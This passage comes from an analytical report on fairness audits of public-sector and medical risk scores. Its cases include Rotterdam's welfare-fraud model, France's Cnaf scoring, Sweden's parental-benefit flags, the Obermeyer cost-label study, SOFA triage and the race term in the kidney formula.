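None of these tests shows who broke the rules. The city withheld the labels, so Lighthouse couldn't check whether women and men with the same score broke the rules equally often. If one group broke them more often, an accurate model would give that group higher scores.

There are good reasons to doubt the model's accuracy, however. About half the people in the training data had a recorded breach, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of the city's welfare recipients. The city had pooled random checks with investigations that followed anonymous tips and with "theme" investigations, which might cover, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more breaches than theme investigations did, and women were investigated mainly because of tips, the model would rate women as riskier because of how they had been selected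 for investigation. Lighthouse offers this as a hypothetical, since it doesn't know which groups the mixture affected.

The problem is clearest for age, which was nearly three times as important to the model as any other input. Younger people got higher scores, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. The higher scores for young people were therefore based on very little data about them.

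Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that refers to breaches found per check, the city would have found about 32 breaches in 100 checks instead of 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". Both descriptions could be fair, because checking the people with the highest scores can uncover some extra breaches even if the model ranks most people little better than chance.

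The city accepted the findings and said that its own tests had shown similar bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy. The developers had written a script to check whether any group was over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

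### A child-risk model trained on family separations

Auditors had broader access to data for the Latin American child-welfare model whose headline figure was 0.94. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) published the findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* in July 2026, six years after their organisation, Eticas, delivered its report to the responsible ministry. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it. The paper doesn't name the country or the international funder that prompted the audit.

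The model drew on 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records, for 3.9 million children. Each month it produced priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with suggested alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores. Officials described the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model was trained to predict entry into a protection programme that separated the child from the family. Of five candidate labels, this was the easiest to predict, but not necessarily the closest to a violation of the child's rights. Separation also depends on judges, places in care and whether a case reaches the agency, so many children suffer serious harm without receiving a positive label.

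The authorities separated about 3 children in 1,000 from their families. If the ministry used the model for all 3.9 million children, there would be about 11,700 separations and 195,000 alerts. The model detected 73 per cent of separations, so about 8,500 alerts, or 4 in 100, would concern children who were separated. That is nearly 15 times the rate among children chosen at random. The other 96 in 100 alerts would concern children who were not separated, which matters most if an alert makes a caseworker more inclined to remove the child.

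The 0.94 is the chance that a randomly chosen separated child has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not separated. That chance doesn't depend on how common separations are, so their rarity did not, strictly speaking, inflate it, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that it did. Their practical warning is still sound, because when an outcome is this rare, even a model that ranks children well will produce mostly false alerts, and a caseworker can't tell this from the 0.94.

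The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status. Indigenous children still received higher predicted risks than other children (1.0 versus 0.78 on the auditors' disparity ratio), and leaving out the variable only made the difference harder to monitor. By contrast, the model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The auditors think migrant children were probably under-recorded, since many lack a national identification number.

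The audit cannot show how much of either gap reflected real differences in danger, because the only outcome on record was separation. Indigenous children may have faced more hardship, or the authorities may have been quicker to separate them from their families. Either would raise their scores.

Poverty had a clearer effect. Scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's average income fell. A child with a relative who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Some of this difference may reflect a real risk that runs in families, but it also creates a feedback loop, because one contact with the agency raises the whole family's scores. The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Having information about the mother on file roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction, while having information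 about the father reduced it to about a third.

The developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information from both training and testing, but the system still scored these children every month. Some rare inputs also had large weights. For example, the records showed substance abuse for only 0.3 per cent of mothers, which left few cases for estimating its effect. The auditors recommended removing such inputs from the model and handling them with explicit rules.

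Eticas sells audits, so it could benefit from the article's call for funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Eticas had publicly warned before the audit began that the model would detect poverty, so it was not neutral when it reported that finding. Because the country is unnamed, no government has replied and nobody else can check the figures. But the ministry could easily disprove the claims about detection rates and missing age groups, if they were false, by releasing the report and the results behind it. The auditors don't know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and they assume the system is still in use.

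### France publishes its weights

France's family-benefits agency, Cnaf, oversees monthly payments to 13.8 million households and scores the households to find those most likely to have been overpaid. The agency built one version of the model in 2018 from data covering October 2015 to March 2017, and local offices had used it since late 2019, according to Cnaf (2026). In October 2024, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more organisations joined them in January 2026, the lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France announced in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

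That same month the agency replaced the model and published its code online for the first time. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the new version looks for overpayments of more than €600 over six months. It combines two formulas, one with 17 inputs and one with 11, because France began pre-filling claimants' income declarations in 2025 and earlier periods need separate treatment. The developers left out nationality, sex and address. They also left out the results of earlier checks, which should weaken any feedback loop through a household's own history.

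Both formulas use logistic regression, in which each characteristic of a household multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number, the odds ratio. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the plaintiffs' court brief of 30 January, lists many of these ratios. In the formula for pre-filled periods, receiving more than €250 a month of in-work benefit multiplies the odds by 2.6. Having a child over 19 multiplies them by 2.1, and having two or more changes in entitlement to minimum-income benefit within two years multiplies them by 1.8. An income of twice the minimum wage multiplies them by 0.4.

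If a household starts with a 5 per cent chance of an overpayment (odds of 1 to 19), having the first three characteristics together multiplies the odds by 9.8 and raises the chance to 34 per cent. If the household has none of the three and an income of twice the minimum wage, the chance falls to 2 per cent.

Scores still differed between groups even though the model left out nationality and sex. The agency's statistics department studied all claimants in 2024 and found several groups over-represented among the top 5 per cent of scores, including single parents, especially single mothers, and households in which the claimant or partner was a national of a non-EU country. The same groups were over-represented under the 2018 model. The brief does not give the size of these disparities, so their severity is hard to judge.

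Part of the pattern follows from the label, an overpayment of more than €600 in six months. A household that receives less than €100 a month cannot be overpaid that much, however many mistakes it makes. The model therefore tends to pick out families with larger benefits, who are often poor and have complicated claims. Cnaf accepted in its defence that the targeting falls "by construction" more on low-income households than on richer ones, though less on those with no income. It added that random selection, or selection by the largest payments, would put different pressure on some groups. That is true, but random selection would give every household the same chance of a check.

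Cnaf also argued that the department's study was unreliable, that the agency needs the inputs anyway to calculate benefits, and that a human decides whom to check. The plaintiffs replied that a study of every claimant has no sampling error, and that information needed to calculate a payment is not necessarily a fair reason to suspect someone. To dispute the claim about human control, they cited minutes from November 2025 in which the agency's ethics committee noted that staff check almost all files in the top 1 per cent of scores. The score therefore almost entirely determines whether those households are checked.

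The strongest point in the agency's favour is that the model seems to find a lot of fraud for the number of checks it selects. In 2024 it selected 6.5 per cent of the 2.5 million checks that involved documents or visits, and an explanatory note by Cnaf attributes 26 per cent of detected fraud to it. These shares don't measure fraud among households that the agency rarely checks. The committee's minutes, published by Cnaf (2025), record a warning that a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid, because the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon such targeting models.

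In January 2026 Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of the version that the plaintiffs first challenged, so outsiders can't compare the old weights with the new ones. The plaintiffs have asked the court to rule against the new model if it rejects their case against the old one.

### Sex and care duties in Austria

Austria's public employment service openly used sex, along with care duties, as an input to a model that sorted unemployed people into three tiers (Galdón-Clavell, 2026, *Applied and Filtered*). The service planned to ration support by tier, which would have put women, older people and disabled people at a disadvantage because the model gave them lower scores. It had only tested the model when Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, before the national launch planned for 2021. Allhutter and colleagues examined the system in 2020, and Achterhold and colleagues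 evaluated parts of it with empirical data in 2025.

In the Austrian case, by contrast, the records could be accurate and still cause harm. If employers hesitate to hire mothers, or if childcare is scarce, women with care duties will take longer to find work, and a good forecast will reflect this. The main question is whether people with poor prospects should get less help or more, and better accuracy would not answer it.

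Galdón-Clavell's own audit examined Barcelona's municipal employment service, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but in the middle salary band staff shortlisted women at 79 per cent of the men's rate. The vendor kept its matching and ranking rules secret from the service and the auditors, so the audit could not determine how much of the gap came from the software and how much from the staff.

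### Sweden's outcomes without the model

In Sweden, the Social Insurance Agency refused to release its code or its list of inputs. Lighthouse Reports sent requests for three years from October 2021, and the agency usually replied that disclosure would help fraudsters. When the journalists tested the agency by requesting figures it had already published in its annual reports, it said those were confidential too.

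Instead, the agency's supervisory body, ISF, released the case data behind its report, which had concluded in 2018 that one of the models did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 over temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who stay at home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The journalists could use the random cases to estimate how often each group made mistakes, which was impossible in Rotterdam.

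The table gives approximate ratios between groups. A ratio of 2 in the first column means that the model selected people from the first group twice as often as people from the second.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
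| Below and above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The result for women is the hardest to defend. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men. A sample of about 1,000 could miss a difference of a few percentage points, and because the model selected only about one applicant in 200, even a small difference could have a larger effect on who was selected. But flags of women were correct slightly less often than flags of men, whereas one would expect them to be correct at least as often if women really had been riskier.

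The other three comparisons are more ambiguous. Flags of people with a foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often as flags of people with a Swedish background, so the agency could argue that it had good reason to select them. A critic could reply that, among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as those with a Swedish background. Both are right, for the reasons Chouldechova set out. The false positive ratios also add less information than they seem to, because they usually stay close to the selection ratios when an agency flags so few people. All the figures depend on investigators having searched random and flagged cases equally hard, which the data can't confirm.

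The agency later designed its own two-step fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share among people selected by the model is double or half its share in a random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares their share of flags with their share of correct flags. When Lighthouse applied the test to the 2017 data, the model passed. The journalists calculated that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed the first step, so no one would have had to ask whether the difference was justified.

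The agency did not dispute Lighthouse's analysis. It argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage because a human always makes the final decision. It also argued that its models are more accurate than random selection. When the journalists asked why it had an equal-treatment test if selection harmed nobody, the agency said only that it had considered the test "appropriate".

The agency's definition of fraud is a separate problem. To estimate fraud in this benefit, it counts an application as fraudulent if two or more days were paid wrongly, although nobody has established the parents' intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes count as fraudulent. A four-day threshold would reduce the share to just over 6 per cent. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days.

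Lighthouse could not tell which inputs caused the disparities. It also could not examine combinations such as women with a foreign background, because the data came in separate files for each trait. The agency refused to release newer figures, so its current models may be better or worse than the 2017 model.

### Documents and interviews in Denmark and Telangana

GIJN's *How We Did It* is Amnesty International's account of its research into Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits agency, between May 2022 and April 2024. Amnesty had no access to a model or outcome data and relied on redacted design documents, 34 interviews and two focus groups.

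The documents describe Really Single, a model meant to predict whether people who claim benefits as single are living with a partner. Inputs about housing and "atypical" residence strongly influence its score. Another model, Model Abroad, scores claimants' ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Amnesty argues that Really Single could target households with three generations at one address, which are common among migrants, and that Model Abroad discriminates by national origin.

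This is good evidence of what the agency chose to measure. For Model Abroad, the input itself may be discriminatory. For Really Single, the documents show only that a disparity is plausible, because Amnesty couldn't compare the scores of different groups or find out how often flags were wrong. Unlike the model files, the interviews show what being under suspicion is like. One person compared it to "sitting at the end of the gun". But Amnesty found many of its participants through disability and migrant organisations, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are.

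The agency rejected Amnesty's proposal for a joint audit, saying that the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models. It also said that it held no demographic data on the people it had scored and that it continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. If so, even the agency cannot check whether it had scored groups differently. The Danish authorities disputed some of Amnesty's findings.

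Amnesty tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that performs entity resolution, or deciding whether entries in different databases refer to the same person. An error could attach one person's income or property to another's file. The authorities denied Amnesty access, so in 2024 it published its intended method and its human rights findings instead, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard report. Without test results, nobody can say how often the system matches the wrong people or whether its mistakes harm some groups more than others.

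### How few systems have had an audit

Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America. For most, there is no public information on who operates them, whether they are still in use or how well they work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia combined, or ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. They found no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In the United Kingdom, by comparison, a 2024 government study identified 524 firms that sell services for checking AI systems.

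The two counts don't give a rate of auditing because they cover different sets of systems. The 234 systems are all in Latin America, and some may no longer be in use. The audits come from several continents, and some concern commercial products. The three academic audits in India, for instance, tested face- and speech-recognition services. Even if all twenty audits had concerned Latin American public systems, they would have covered fewer than one in ten of the 234.

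The few public-sector examples vary greatly in depth. The best-documented is an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital tool. A university laboratory in Buenos Aires used a published method to reconstruct a model that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and found contaminated training data. A court in Buenos Aires ordered experts to examine the city's facial-recognition system, and they found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the legally permitted list of fugitives. In Colombia, a civil-society group could analyse the documents behind a national welfare classification but not its data or code. Researchers in Chile have assessed more than a dozen public models with the agencies that run them and published summaries.

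Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a shortage of funding more than a shortage of skill. They point out that no law required any of their own audits in these regions, and that a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to fund each one. Their organisation sells audits, so it has an interest in this explanation, but their record partly supports it, since they completed the work with small teams and modest budgets.

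In Sweden and Denmark, however, money would not have been enough, because the agencies turned away experienced investigators who were ready to do the work. In the child-risk case, a funder's influence secured broad access to the data, but the commissioning institutions could still withhold the report from the public. An audit requirement would therefore need to cover access and publication as well as payment. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend that funders write publication into the contract before the auditors have any findings.

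## Health priority scores compared with patients' actual health

The auditors of the child-risk model could compare its scores only with its own label, family separations. Hospitals record far more about their patients than any single label, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. Researchers can therefore take patients with the same score and check whether one group is sicker than another. If R is the score, H is a measure of illness and E stands for the average, a score without racial bias satisfies

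E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

at every value of R. This is a test of calibration, but it uses the patient's health in place of the label. A score can be calibrated for its label and still fail this test.

### A score that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) applied this design to a commercial score that US health systems and insurers use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

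The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The health system automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

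Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients identified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is the study's best-known figure, but it overstates what a better model could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the score was calculated, which a model would have to predict.

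The score used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. An auditor who checked only costs would have approved the score as fair, because Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

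### Why equally ill patients cost less

Black patients in the sample cost an average of $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients, because Black patients were sicker. But Black patients cost $1,801 less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that many got care late.

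Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that often come with poverty, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs and a lack of childcare. They also cite evidence that doctors perceive Black patients differently and that many Black patients distrust the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

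The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributed, but any of them produces label bias. The more accurately a model predicts cost, the more closely it reproduces the gap in spending between equally ill patients.

### Changing the label

The researchers next trained three models on the same inputs, each to predict a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

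| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the score to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total cost, which might matter to an insurer, but almost as much of the avoidable cost. Since care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, the health system would have lost little by making this change.

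Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and the difference between these two figures could be due to chance. Their share would have been 26.9 per cent if the patients with the worst predicted health had been chosen from the same score bands.

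The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the measured bias, and the manufacturer helped to produce it despite having an interest in a different answer. But the test is partly circular, because a model trained to predict recorded illnesses will look better when researchers judge it by recorded illnesses.

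### What changed after the study

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sells the score. They told the company to prove that the score was not racially biased or stop using it, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The departments relied on a state law that bars insurers from using discriminatory algorithms. They wrote that the score appeared to "inherently prioritize white patients", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

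Obermeyer and colleagues worked unpaid with the manufacturer on a better label and offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. They described using the new label as a goal for a later version of the score. The 84 per cent therefore comes from a test on past data and doesn't show how many more Black patients later got a nurse.

In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A duty to check inputs is poorly suited to a case like this one, where the fault lay in the label, meaning the outcome the score was trained to predict.

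Later research supports predicting illness rather than cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) measured how readily a model can learn the patterns in each group's data. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed significantly between Black and white patients when the model predicted total or avoidable cost, but not when it predicted active chronic illnesses. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

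Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, uses a model called HCC to predict costs and adjust its payments to private health plans. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compared HCC with Franklin, a machine-learning model. Franklin was much more accurate in every racial group. It also placed 15.8 per cent of Black beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1 per cent under HCC, and 22.9 per cent of Hispanic beneficiaries, compared with 12.2 per cent. Franklin's predictions closely matched actual spending.

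If Medicare adopted Franklin, plans would probably receive less for many Black and Hispanic members. Lower payments would be appropriate if those members were healthy, but if they cost little because they couldn't get care, lower payments would reinforce that problem. Comparing predicted with actual cost can't distinguish between these two cases.

Accuracy also varied by region. Franklin explained 45 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of costs in metropolitan areas and 36 per cent in rural areas, while HCC explained 15 and 11 per cent. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites research in which other models, predicting intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks, performed worse for poorer patients.

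### SOFA and the rationing of intensive care

During the Covid-19 pandemic, US states and hospitals prepared rules for deciding who would get a ventilator or an intensive-care bed if there were not enough. Most of these rules used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six areas: breathing, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and the nervous system. Patients with the lowest totals go first, on the assumption that they are the most likely to survive. Doctors wrote SOFA as a fixed rule, so biased training data can't explain its errors. Researchers can still test it for bias by comparing hospital death rates between groups of patients with the same score.

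Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 US hospitals. The table uses the priority groups from a system developed in Pennsylvania.

| SOFA score | White patients in group | Black patients in group | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
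| 0–5 (first priority) | 68.0% | 66.9% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–8 | 19.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 9–11 | 8.2% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more (last priority) | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Black patients in the first two groups died less often than white patients in the same groups, so SOFA overstated their risk. Ranking everyone by their true chance of survival would have given some Black patients higher priority. In the third group, however, Black patients died more often, although that difference could be due to chance.

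At the same SOFA score, Black patients had about 2 per cent lower odds of death. Age explains part of this difference, because SOFA does not include age and Black patients in the study were nearly eight years younger on average. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the difference fell to about 1 per cent.

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested whether adding age would help. They studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between 2020 and 2022, and sampled them so that 90 per cent had Covid-19. They built their models on data from the Chicago area and tested them at ten hospitals in and around St Louis, with these results:

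| Group | Died | Predicted from SOFA | Predicted from SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

Accounting for age made the predictions more accurate in all three groups, but it removed little of the error for Black patients. The figures for Hispanic patients come from only 58 people.

The errors by age were much larger than those by race. SOFA predicted that 13 per cent of patients under 40 would die, but only 5 per cent did. It predicted that 14 per cent of patients over 80 would die, but 31 per cent did. The change that Hermsen and colleagues recommend would reduce racial error by using age, which is also a protected characteristic. Many states had removed age from their rules after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights.

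SOFA was also barely better than chance at ranking these patients. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score about 54 per cent of the time, and adding age raised this to 62 per cent. Rationing by SOFA would therefore have been close to a lottery for patients of every race, even though it would have been presented as a medical judgement.

Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two similar scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially among African American and Hispanic patients. It covered 166,751 patients, according to *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, but many came from the database that Miller and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent. *The potential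 impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found that Black Covid-19 patients in a single health system had higher SOFA scores than white patients, but it found no significant difference in deaths between the two groups.

None of the hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied put its rationing rules into force. They therefore estimated how SOFA would have affected patients, and doctors in a real emergency might have departed from the rules.

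### Oxygen readings and kidney values

SOFA's breathing points depend on how much oxygen reaches the blood. The best measurement needs a sample from an artery, but staff often use a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the finger. These devices can overstate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared the two methods in patients whose oximeters showed a seemingly safe oxygen level of 92 to 96 per cent. Arterial samples showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7 per cent of the readings from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients.

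This error can delay treatment in ordinary care, but in SOFA it would make a Black patient look healthier and so raise their priority, which is the opposite of the overall bias. Miller and colleagues found no significant racial difference in deaths among patients with equal breathing scores, and their main result held when they used only arterial measurements.

The kidney points contributed more to overstating Black patients' risk. They depend on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients with equally good kidney function, so they can get more SOFA points for the same degree of organ failure. At equal kidney scores, Black patients' odds of death were 9 per cent lower than white patients'. Black patients in the study were also more likely to have long-term kidney disease (20.4 per cent against 11.9 per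 cent), so some high readings may have reflected an old condition rather than the sudden organ failure that SOFA is meant to detect. The blood-clotting points, however, understated Black patients' risk.

### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors estimate how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size, from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. A higher result means healthier kidneys. Doctors had long tried to correct for the difference in creatinine between Black patients and others by adding a term for race. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

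The race adjustment could delay a transplant for Black patients. In the United States, adults who don't yet need dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine did not, because the adjustment raised the estimate to about 20.9 (18 × 1.159). The Black patient qualified only once the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3.

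In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function without using race. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find Black candidates who had received too little credit for waiting time because of the old formula, and to apply for a correction. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years of credited waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system.

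Few other corrections of a biased medical score have reached as many identifiable people as this one. But credit for extra waiting time could not help patients who had died or whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant. And because the supply of kidneys did not increase, some other candidates had to wait longer.

Removing race had mixed effects on the accuracy of the estimates. In 2021, Inker and colleagues, who developed the new formula, compared estimates from several versions with direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows the median error for each version, where a plus sign means that the formula overestimated kidney function.

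| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 formula without its race term | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| New formula without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Defenders of the race term can cite the middle row, where deleting the term and changing nothing else roughly doubled the size of the error for Black patients. As in Corbett-Davies and Goel's example of drug arrests, a model may need to include a person's group to use another input accurately. The new formula spreads the error more evenly, but partly by making estimates for other patients worse.

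Critics of the race term reply that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's creatinine. There was no sensible way to apply the formula to a patient with one Black parent. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant or a visit to a specialist, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or prescribe too little of it. Which error is worse depends on the decision, so no single formula can be the fairest for every use.

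The best way to resolve the dispute is to use a better measurement. Inker and colleagues found that formulas that omit race and use both creatinine and cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate than the new creatinine formula and had smaller racial differences. Other specialties have faced the same question. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided that doctors should not consider race when they interpret lung-function tests.

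### Robot Laura's alerts

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank, which published the audit as *Robô Laura: Auditoria algorítmica* (2021).

The developers trained the general model to predict death in hospital, using data from about 121,000 hospital visits. Its inputs are five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, the patient's age and sex, the room and ward, and the length of the stay. The auditors tested it on 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil and excluded the few records of children.

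The system flagged 31.2 per cent of the men, of whom 17.4 per cent died, and 26.2 per cent of the women, of whom 12.3 per cent died. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this over-prediction as deliberate. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 0.069, which they link to the staff's capacity to respond. A low threshold produces many false alarms but few missed deaths. Here the system missed 12 of 235 deaths among men and 11 of 186 among women.

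The auditors were mainly concerned that the score underestimated the risk for younger women, and they advised the developers to warn hospitals about this. The finding is based on very small counts.

| Age | Men's deaths missed | Women's deaths missed |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |
| 40–59 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 4 of 52 (7.7%) |
| 60 and over | 9 of 155 (5.8%) | 6 of 122 (4.9%) |

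Among patients under 40, the system missed one death among men and one among women, so a single different outcome could have reversed the comparison. The result for women aged 40 to 59 rests on slightly more cases, but the two rates would have been almost equal if the system had caught two more deaths. A warning takes little effort and may be sensible, but the data don't establish that the system fails younger women.

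The auditors also relied on the share of alerts that were correct, which among patients under 40 was 19 of 28 for men and 11 of 28 for women. The lower figure shows that more of the alerts for women were false, but the auditors took it as a sign that the system underestimated women's risk. Chouldechova's identity predicts such a gap, because 14 per cent of the younger men died and only 5.5 per cent of the younger women. The system flagged similar shares of the survivors, 7 per cent of the men and 8 per cent of the women.

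The alerts' accuracy is also hard to measure because the hospital was already using the system. If a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the alert counts as a false alarm. Faster responses to one group would therefore make the alerts for that group look less accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for the same problem and ruled out a large effect of the care programme on their measures of health. The Brazilian audit compared only sexes and age groups, not races or income groups.

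### When illness is missing from the record

Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses from diagnoses. Illnesses often go unrecorded, because patients are diagnosed only if they see a doctor who recognises the problem. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients than among white patients, the true gap was wider than the recorded 4.8 illnesses against 3.8, and if they missed less, it was narrower. The blood tests in the hospital's records are only a partial check, because doctors decide whom to test.

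Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Label Is Not the Disease* by using UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from every participant at enrolment. They compared the blood test results with the medical records of 186,449 people.

| Blood result in the range for | No record of the condition at enrolment | Of these, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
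| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

Disadvantaged groups were not always less likely to have an illness recorded. Over five years, the share of previously unrecorded anaemia that doctors recognised was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived fifth, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Differences in severity did not explain either gap. For diabetes, however, the adjusted results pointed to slower recognition in non-white participants. Researchers therefore can't assume which group's illness incomplete diagnoses understate.

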